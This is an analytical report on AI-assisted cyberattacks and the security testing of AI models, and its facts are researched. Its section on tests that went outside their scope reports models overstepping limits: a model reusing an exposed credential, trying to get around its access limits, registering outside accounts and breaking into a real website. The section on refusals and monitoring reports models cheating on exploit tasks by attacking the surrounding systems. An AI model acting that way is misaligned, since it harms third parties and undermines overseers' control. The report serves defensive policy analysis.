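Artex's developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and removed the code on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet. A count covering June to late November found 8,427, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. The larger figure probably includes panels that had since gone offline, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that some panels belong to researchers and authorised testers. The counts therefore do not measure the number of attackers,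 but they show that the tool kept spreading after the original was removed.

On 5 December, the FBI extended its warning to the whole class of tools, without naming victims or giving a number of incidents. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the bureau wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate systems automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. This approach would suit the clinic receptionist's laptop better than the records server during surgery hours.

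### The European Commission

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October, confirmed it four days later and disclosed it on 19 November, after the news site Politico had reported it. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reports that he would not name the tool or the attackers, or assess the scale of the attack. The identification of Artex comes from an EU official, who told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had recognised it. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) repeats this account.

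The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. Some of the disruption came from the Commission taking several services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no evidence of a breach affecting staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission said it had contained many elements of the campaign, but nobody has published what the agents did or which of their attempts failed.

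Regnier defended the four-week delay, arguing that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission did notify the individuals it considered affected.

### The rise since September

On 24 November, the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, discusses what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are scaffolds like Artex and Cairn that were built mainly for testing but that attackers have adopted. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity.

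The centre found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with security tools already available to a typical attacker. It still credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failures and cost little to run. They are noisy and easy to detect, though the centre warns that future versions may be stealthier. Good ordinary security could have prevented nearly everything the centre had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the post.

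CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at US federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA says the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

The zero-day in the Cairn campaign against universities in East Asia doesn't contradict the British finding. Nobody had reported the flaw, but it was a well-known type of programming mistake. The finding also covers only the incidents the centre had seen.

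Neither agency has published a count, so the size of the rise is unknown. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the year's record number of patches. An increase that began in September could easily have gone unnoticed for a few weeks. Part of the rise may also come from better recognition, because once an agency has described Artex traffic, organisations can identify attacks they would earlier have recorded as ordinary scanning.

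### Tests that went outside their scope

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its model accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation.

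OpenAI (2026) published an account of two such incidents on 4 August. One occurred during an evaluation that the AI Security Institute began on 25 July, in which agents had to take over three connected simulated networks. The institute had turned off the filters that block hacking requests, and it gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. The instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. The institute considers this omission a possible cause of the incident.

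The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Seventeen involved another company's models and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the Sol events, the model used a login credential that the other company's agent had left in public, tried to get around limits on its access, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and the institute found no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. Sol was pursuing the goal of the exercise, but none of these actions were needed to reach it.

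The other incident happened at Irregular. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them some. The fictional company in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI says this took only a basic vulnerability, not a sophisticated escape. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

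OpenAI treats an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a separate incident. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the intrusion, that the environments where people develop and test models need better security as the models improve.

An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

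### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October, people disagreed about whether a test was authorised at all. Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages.

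Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the company's bug bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic also said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026).

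The two companies could agree on every fact about the intrusion and still disagree about whether it was authorised. In a bug bounty, nobody signs a contract for a particular test, so the published rules have to define which systems outsiders may attack and how far they may go after getting in. "Research standards" are a weaker basis for permission because the system's owner didn't write them. The third-party software complicates this further, because a customer usually can't authorise an attack on its supplier's systems. A person who reached a folder of salary records could stop at the first file and report the problem, but an agent needs an instruction to stop there, and preferably a technical limit as well.

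### What authorisation requires when an agent acts

An AI agent cannot hold authorisation or be held accountable for exceeding it, so the people who set it up and run it are responsible. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, internet access, credential handling, monitoring, stopping conditions and incident notification. Ordinary rules of engagement already cover most of these. Gaps in those rules are more dangerous with agents, because agents try routes that a person would know to avoid.

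The scope has to cover everything an agent can reach. If the clinic lists the booking site and the records server as in scope and the heart monitors as out of scope, it hasn't addressed the rest of the internet. A human tester would understand that this doesn't allow opening accounts with outside companies, but some of the institute's agents opened accounts despite having a similar list. The clinic should therefore state which outside services the agent may contact and what it may do there, and forbid everything else.

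Written limits also need enforcement. Irregular's models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. A firewall that blocked outside addresses would have protected the real website whatever the models had been told. The newer version of PentestGPT similarly has an ordinary program, not the model, check the scope. Someone still has to test the barrier before the agents start, as NIST's advice to check who owns each address implies.

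A person needs to watch or be on call during the work, as a researcher was throughout the ARTEMIS study. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation started. Monitoring data volume can catch a large transfer, but would probably miss an agent that registered an account. An alert for any contact with an unlisted service would be more useful, because no one can read thousands of actions as they happen.

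The people running the test also need a complete record that the agent can't alter, because the agent's summary may be wrong. Network logs kept on a separate machine would show which outside systems the agent contacted, and therefore whom to warn. CISA recommends separate, tamper-proof logs to organisations defending themselves, and they are just as useful in a test.

Someone must have the authority and the means to stop the agent. The institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Stopping the model alone might not have been enough, because a server that an agent has exposed to the internet can keep running after the agent stops, and credentials it has copied work until somebody cancels them. At the clinic, the technician on call should be able to disconnect the test machines and cancel the temporary accounts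 without waiting for the manager.

Cleanup may then extend to systems that neither the clinic nor the testers own. The institute can delete its simulated network when a test ends, but an account with an outside provider stays open until someone closes it. Testers should also check whether the agent exposed any of their own credentials, since Sol used a credential that another company's agent had exposed.

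Everyone affected by an intrusion should hear about it promptly, including the owners of systems outside the test. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after it detected the problem, and OpenAI published its account the next day. Irregular notified the affected third parties. The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months. Six days may be reasonable for working out what happened, but owners can't change passwords or check for damage until they know about the intrusion. A test agreement could require a first warning within a day and a full explanation later.

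### What the case reports can establish

The Cairn records show that agents found and exploited a zero-day in a real attack with very little direction. The institute's investigation shows that a capable model can go outside the scope of a test even when the instructions name the targets.

Case reports aren't a random sample of misuse or of tests that exceeded their authorisation. Amazon saw the Cairn campaign only because the campaign's operator left a server open, and a more careful attacker would not appear in the report. Decoys record only the attackers who fall for them. Anthropic can see misuse of its own models but not of the Chinese models that the FBI found most often in Artex.

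Noisy attacks are easier to detect, which biases the case reports in the other direction. If attackers run 1,000 campaigns, half of them with AI agents, and defenders notice the agents more often, AI agents will account for more than half of the detected campaigns.

| | Campaigns | Share noticed | Number noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI agents | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Without AI agents | 500 | 5% | 25 |

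AI agents would account for 80% of known campaigns but only half of all campaigns. If later frameworks became harder to detect, known cases could fall while attacks rose.

Official reports don't include the missing totals. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. No total number of runs has been published for the institute's 19 events either, so they can't be used to calculate how often models leave their scope.

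Several alerts about Artex may rest on the same evidence, so descriptions of it by five organisations do not amount to five independent confirmations of how dangerous it is. The FBI's warning draws on research by security companies, and CISA's alert refers readers to the FBI, the British centre, Google and Microsoft.

Many of the reporting organisations also have something to sell. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, concluded that the espionage case that Anthropic reported "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare". The two government agencies, which don't sell security products, described faster use of familiar methods. Vendors' reports are worth reading because vendors are often the only ones with access to the records, but their descriptions of what happened deserve more trust than their conclusions about its importance. OpenAI has an interest in stressing that its models escaped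 under unusual test conditions, though its account also describes what the models did wrong.

The timing of the FBI's first Artex alert could also mislead readers, because it came during a series of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting the outages to Artex, and technical faults explained several of them.

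The hardest thing to learn from a case is what would have happened without AI. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes an attacker whom Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, caught using a DeepSeek model. Within minutes, the model identified three vulnerable systems, a task that Unit 42 estimated would have taken a person hundreds of hours, but it then failed to exploit them. Meanwhile, the attacker was breaking into other systems by hand. Counting all of this attacker's victims as victims of AI would attribute the attacker's manual work to the model, although the time saved on choosing targets may have left the attacker free to do more of that work.

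The same doubt applies to the Artex intrusions that took under three hours, because the FBI gives no comparable time for people attacking the same systems without Artex. RAND's randomised trial compared people working with and without AI, but it used practice targets and the weaker assistants of 2025.

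## Whether attackers or defenders gain more, and who should have access

An agent that finds flaws helps both the company that wrote the software and the criminal who wants to break into it. Security specialists disagree about which side gains more, and therefore about who should have access to the strongest models.

### The case that attackers gain more

The argument that attackers gain more has three premises. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything. An attacker can tolerate mistakes that a defender can't. And organisations are slow to install patches, so attackers can use a flaw long after it is discovered.

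*One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), by Dave Chismon, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer for architecture, concentrated on the second premise. Chismon began with a maxim he credited to the computer security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. According to Martin, Chismon's point is that attackers get a clear sign of success. An exploit works or it doesn't, and an agent can keep trying until it does. A defender who changes a firewall rule gets no such sign, because if nothing happens afterward, the rule may have worked or nobody may have attacked.

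Defenders also work on live systems. A faulty patch can cut off everyone who works from home, while a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He wrote that a botched defence that shuts down the company's computers would look much like an attack to some board members, except that they have nobody to reprimand after an attack.

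*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists some of the political problems: finding the money to replace an old server, agreeing on a time to install updates, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. An AI product solves none of these. Heaton sells advice to businesses with no security team, but the examples come from the NCSC.

### How well the premises hold

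The first premise rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose a company has 100 services that anyone on the internet can reach, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could exploit today. The chance that at least one service has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the company takes 80 of the services off the internet, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

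One weakness often only gets the attacker into the network, though, and they then have to cross it without being stopped. After the first machine, a single mistake by the attacker can end the attack. If the attack takes 20 more steps and each has a 10% chance of raising an alert that somebody acts on, the attacker finishes only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. This protects only organisations that respond to alerts. The clinic has nobody on watch at night, so it gets little benefit.

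The second premise is true of live systems but much less so of software development. A developer can run an agent on a copy of a program, where a crash harms nobody and proves that the flaw is real. The AI Cyber Challenge could score its entrants automatically in this way. Tests can also show whether a patch stops the crash, although they may miss something else that the patch breaks. Developers therefore get much the same clear signal as attackers.

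Some attackers can't tolerate errors either. A criminal who runs Artex against thousands of companies loses almost nothing when one blocks it, but a spy who wants to stay inside a ministry for a year could lose that access and a valuable zero-day by making an error. The operator of the Cairn campaign lost a zero-day after leaving a single server open.

The evidence for the third premise is strong, since even state-backed attackers often use flaws that already have a patch. But firms may delay patching for reasons other than negligence. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a letter from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The chair warned that faster patching could itself cause disruption if firms' testing and recovery can't keep up. A British government pilot had a related difficulty. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that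 AI showed promise, but that prioritising, reviewing and writing patches all had to be done without overwhelming the people involved.

Slow patching comes from how organisations work, so it could change. In three weeks, some of Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in code they controlled. The clinic will probably always patch more slowly, because it depends on its suppliers and can't take the records server down whenever an update arrives.

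### The case for defenders

The NCSC's annual review in November 2026 was more hopeful than Chismon had been six weeks earlier. Martin reports its judgement that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders run the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The review added that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment and careful adoption. The two views are compatible, because Chismon was describing how freely each side can use agents now, while the review was describing what defenders' position makes possible.

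Defenders who own the code also see it first. They can fix a flaw before release, as SQLite's developers did with the one Big Sleep found, so attackers never get to use it against users. Searching is also faster now. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said models were finding vulnerabilities in government systems that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find.

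Defenders also benefit from scale, because a developer can fix a flaw once and protect every user who installs the fix, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. This advantage depends on how quickly users update, because attackers can reuse a working exploit against anyone who hasn't installed the fix, and agents reduce the effort each break-in takes.

Most organisations don't own the code they run. A clinic, for example, can't search or repair the software in its heart monitors. The manufacturer can, but the clinic suffers if the manufacturer doesn't. Martin reports that the British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products, which would move some of the cost of breaches to the companies that can prevent them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argued in 2025 that people already know how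 to build secure products but have too little commercial reason to do it.

NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report*, a commentary by a security company, adds that defenders can use the best models openly, while attackers have to hide what they are doing. This advantage only helps defenders who have access to those models.

### The next few years and after

A simple model shows why the balance between attackers and defenders may differ in the short and long term. Suppose programmers add b new flaws to a system each year, and defenders find and fix a share r of its flaws. The number of flaws settles at b / r. With 100 new flaws a year and a 20% repair rate, there are 500 flaws. If AI raises the repair rate to 50%, the number eventually falls to 200, but it is still 350 after one year and 275 after two. In the meantime, attackers with the same tools could search for the remaining flaws.

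AI could also change b, the number of new flaws a year. If developers used AI to write twice as much code of the same quality, b would be 200 and the total would settle at 400, so most of the improvement would disappear. If they searched all new code for flaws before releasing it, b would fall instead. The model assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that all users install the repairs.

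For the next year or two, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders at organisations that patch slowly and have nobody monitoring their systems. Defenders will get the main benefits only after they have searched old code for vulnerabilities, replaced old equipment and learned to update faster. Large software companies could do this within a few years, but small organisations may manage it only when their suppliers do most of the work.

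### Official forecasts

In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The agencies predict that AI will transform both attack and defence, and add that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Their advice is mostly familiar: connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They also urge defenders to use AI themselves.

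The NCSC's forecasts have become more specific. In an assessment that looked ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. Its successor, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), extends to 2028. Martin reports that the centre considers it "highly likely" that, by then, criminals will have used AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. It also expects China and Russia to use AI "routinely" in their cyber operations.

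The headline of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presents the attacks as certain, but the forecast was "highly likely", which means a probability of roughly 80% to 90% on the scale that British intelligence analysts use. A single attack would fulfil the forecast, so it gives little idea of how much damage to expect. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much.

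The NCSC's tone became more urgent on 1 December, after two OpenAI models took over the Zero Energy range. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells organisations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the centre considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. The centre thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those without basic protections. It also warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

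The centre doesn't estimate that proportion, and AISI's tests could hardly provide a figure, since Zero Energy is a single network. The centre advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", which the clinic could manage only if updates installed automatically.

The June warning has proved fairly accurate about capability, but the evidence on harm is weaker. In early November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks but gave no count.

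The British government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks across the country, and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. He suggested starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and judging other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

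### Capability thresholds

AI companies decide in advance which abilities would require stronger precautions. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is "Critical" for cyber security under the company's Preparedness Framework if, without human help, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model is also "Critical" if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

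On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to training and testing, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI reports that Astra had escaped a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

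Those results support the first condition. AISI's Zero Energy result supports the second, though that network wasn't fully hardened. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which is evidence against a Critical rating. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the framework doesn't give a number for "many" or a test for "hardened".

OpenAI released Astra within weeks of giving it the rating, after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The threshold therefore triggers precautions rather than banning release. One objection is that OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it and stood to profit from the release. But it also delayed parts of the model's development and release, and published a rating that could deter customers. Outside testers such as AISI provide a partial check, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

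### Vetted access

Companies can also restrict the strongest abilities to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cyber security functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, now part of a three-level access scheme, works on the same principle.

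The benefits are easy to see, since Anthropic's partners found thousands of serious flaws in their own software. The harm that vetting prevents is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe attacks that didn't happen. Vetting can fail when attackers use somebody else's account, and one Artex operation stole credentials for AI services. Whitehouse quotes the NCSC's finding that attackers combine agent frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

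The main objection to restricting access is that it's unfair, because large companies can prove who they are and what they want to test more easily than a freelance tester, a student or a volunteer who maintains a software library. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that human experts can't simply substitute for the new tools, so access to the tools will become part of the minimum standard for defence. Organisations that get access then depend on a few AI companies, which the commentary describes as a long-term problem for government and critical infrastructure.

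AI companies can reply that a small organisation doesn't need an account if its suppliers have one. A clinic, for example, would benefit if the manufacturer of its heart monitors and the developers of its server software had searched their own code for vulnerabilities. This wouldn't help with the clinic's booking site, which only a small local firm knows well. That firm, or a tester it can afford, would have to qualify for access.

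### Refusals and monitoring

Most users get a version of the model that refuses some requests, while other software watches for misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to elicit prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests used OpenAI's own requests and don't show what share of real attackers would fail, so the other safeguards matter too. OpenAI also runs classifiers on conversations, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and looks for abuse afterwards.

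Monitoring has caught real attackers, including the espionage group that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, but some of the group's intrusions succeeded first. It also catches models that exceed their instructions. An OpenAI test gave models very hard exploit tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is a large improvement, but the test was modelled on one known incident, and a model could still misbehave in other ways.

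These safeguards also block some requests from legitimate testers, because testers and attackers send many of the same requests. Suppose a company receives a million security-related requests, 1,000 of them malicious, and its filter blocks 91.5% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. It would block 915 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so about 96% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. The numbers of requests and the 2% are invented. OpenAI didn't give the real rate of wrongful blocks in its announcement, but it expects "more friction than we ultimately intend".

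The refusals in the ARTEMIS study, ExploitGym and RAND's trial are examples of this friction, but none of these studies counted working testers who gave up or changed tools.

An interruption can also be worse than a refusal. If OpenAI's monitor flags an agent as possibly exceeding its authority, people using ChatGPT or the company's coding tool may be able to review the action and continue. If a program connects to the model directly, the task stops. An agent that stopped halfway through the clinic's test could leave its tools and temporary accounts in place, so the testers would need a cleanup plan that doesn't rely on the agent.

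Strict filters may also push legitimate testers towards open-weight models, whose developers can't see or stop what users do with them. The testers would then have weaker tools, and the AI companies would learn less about how testers differ from attackers.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer monitor how the model is used, ban users or withdraw it. People who have the parameters can also often train away the model's refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long defenders have before abilities first seen in restricted models appear in models that anyone can download. It compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models on 70 narrow tasks and on the institute's cyber ranges, including The Last Ones.

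| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that the best open-weight models lag closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The figure from cyber ranges is the less certain one because AISI has few of them. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But these models had only caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in capability AISI had seen. AISI warns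 that open models may not repeat those jumps as quickly.

Open models are also cheaper. A 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. On a long attack, though, the extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

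If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match the September release of GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. A return to a 10-month lag would delay this until July. Both estimates fit the NCSC's expectation that comparable abilities will reach open models during 2027.

Restricting a closed model can therefore delay wide access to its abilities by months, but probably not by years. The delay helps only if defenders use it. In the autumn, maintainers patched about 26 of Anthropic's findings a week. At that rate, they would fix roughly 450 to 790 of the 4,458 waiting findings in 4 to 7 months. Faster patching would make the delay more useful. Giving defenders access well before a model's general release would also give them more time, because AISI measures the lag from the release date.

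Restricting access can help even if the same ability becomes available seven months later, though some people conclude that it is pointless. More organisations will have updated their systems by then, and sophisticated attackers would lack the best model at any given time. Others conclude that developers should not publish the parameters of models with strong hacking skills at all. AISI lists the benefits that would be lost: users can keep their data private, adapt the models, and rely on them not to change. The university security team that built its own alert assistant chose open-weight models to keep its data private. A ban would also need China's cooperation, because many of the strongest open models come from there.

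### Removing attack material from training data

Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, instead left material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

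The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. The rest of the improvement probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which often enables a model to work out how a program can fail. Developers can't remove that skill without making the model worse at everything else.

Unlike a filter, removing knowledge from a model still works after someone downloads it, though people can get around the removal by training the model further or letting it look things up. The developer of a closed model can lift its filters for a tester it has vetted, but a tester who uses Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the same weakened model as a criminal.

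### Publishing tools and findings

Penetration testers have long shared their tools, which helps defenders. A small organisation can test its own systems without buying a commercial product, and other researchers can check whether a tool works as its makers claim. Supporters of open publication add that serious attackers would build such tools anyway.

The main evidence on the other side is that attackers have adopted both Artex and Cairn. Artex also kept spreading after its developer removed the code, which suggests that a developer who might want to restrict a tool has to decide before publishing it.

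How much a developer gains by withholding a scaffold depends on the model. General-purpose coding agents did better than most of the specialised agents that Peng and colleagues tested, so a skilled attacker with a strong model could manage without Artex. But many criminals aren't that skilled, and a ready-made tool saves them work. As a compromise, developers could publish a tool's design, results and failures in full, but give the working attack components only to known researchers. Outsiders then couldn't fully reproduce the results, which is also a problem with Irregular's secret tasks.

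In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developers privately, gives them time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details. Supporters of immediate publication object that users stay exposed without knowing it and that developers without a deadline may do nothing. A deadline, such as Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws, answers the second objection.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each month of independently finding a particular flaw. The chance of discovery is then 10% over one month of secrecy and about 27% (1 − 0.9³) over three. A one-month deadline for publishing the flaw makes users safer if it gets the developers to finish a fix in that time. But if they need three months anyway, attackers can all learn of the flaw two months before a fix exists. Short deadlines therefore suit well-staffed companies better than volunteers, unless finders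 also supply good evidence and a tested patch.

Findings can be published in part. For example, the codes in Anthropic's ledger put its findings on record without giving attackers the details, but they can't help users decide what to switch off in the meantime.

### Legal protection for testers

A person who finds a flaw in someone else's live system without permission may have committed a crime, even if they report it at once. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as passed in 1990, had no defence for people acting in the public interest. The CyberUp Campaign, which includes security companies and researchers, has argued that this deters people from reporting flaws they come across and from studying criminals' servers.

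Other countries have tried different solutions. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main hacking law for good-faith security research, which it defined as research designed to avoid harm. The policy didn't prevent companies from suing researchers or states from prosecuting them. Belgium went further and, since 2023, has protected people who search for flaws without permission if they have no intent to harm or defraud, go no further than necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cyber security authority, and don't publish without that authority's agreement.

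Critics worry that an intruder who gets caught will claim to have been doing research. Conditions like Belgium's make that claim harder to defend, because someone who copied a whole database, or reported nothing until the police contacted them, would fail to meet them. Critics also worry that the owner can't tell a researcher from a criminal during an intrusion and may shut down a service in response. A legal defence can't undo the harm from a shutdown, which is a good reason to exclude fragile systems, such as the clinic's heart monitors, from any general permission.

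AI agents make the conditions harder to meet. A person can decide to stop at the first patient record, but an agent may open hundreds before anyone looks. Courts would have to decide whether someone who started an agent without enforced limits had gone "no further than necessary". Cathedral's dispute with Anthropic shows how much the two sides can disagree about this. A sensible rule would protect testers who restrict what the agent can reach, keep a complete log, and stop it as soon as it has shown a flaw exists.

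Legal protection also doesn't oblige an AI company to serve anyone. A model could still refuse a Belgian researcher's lawful work, or the company could close the researcher's account for attempting it. A company could offer vetted access to people who meet the legal conditions, but it would need a way to check them before the test, while the law mostly judges researchers by what they did afterwards.
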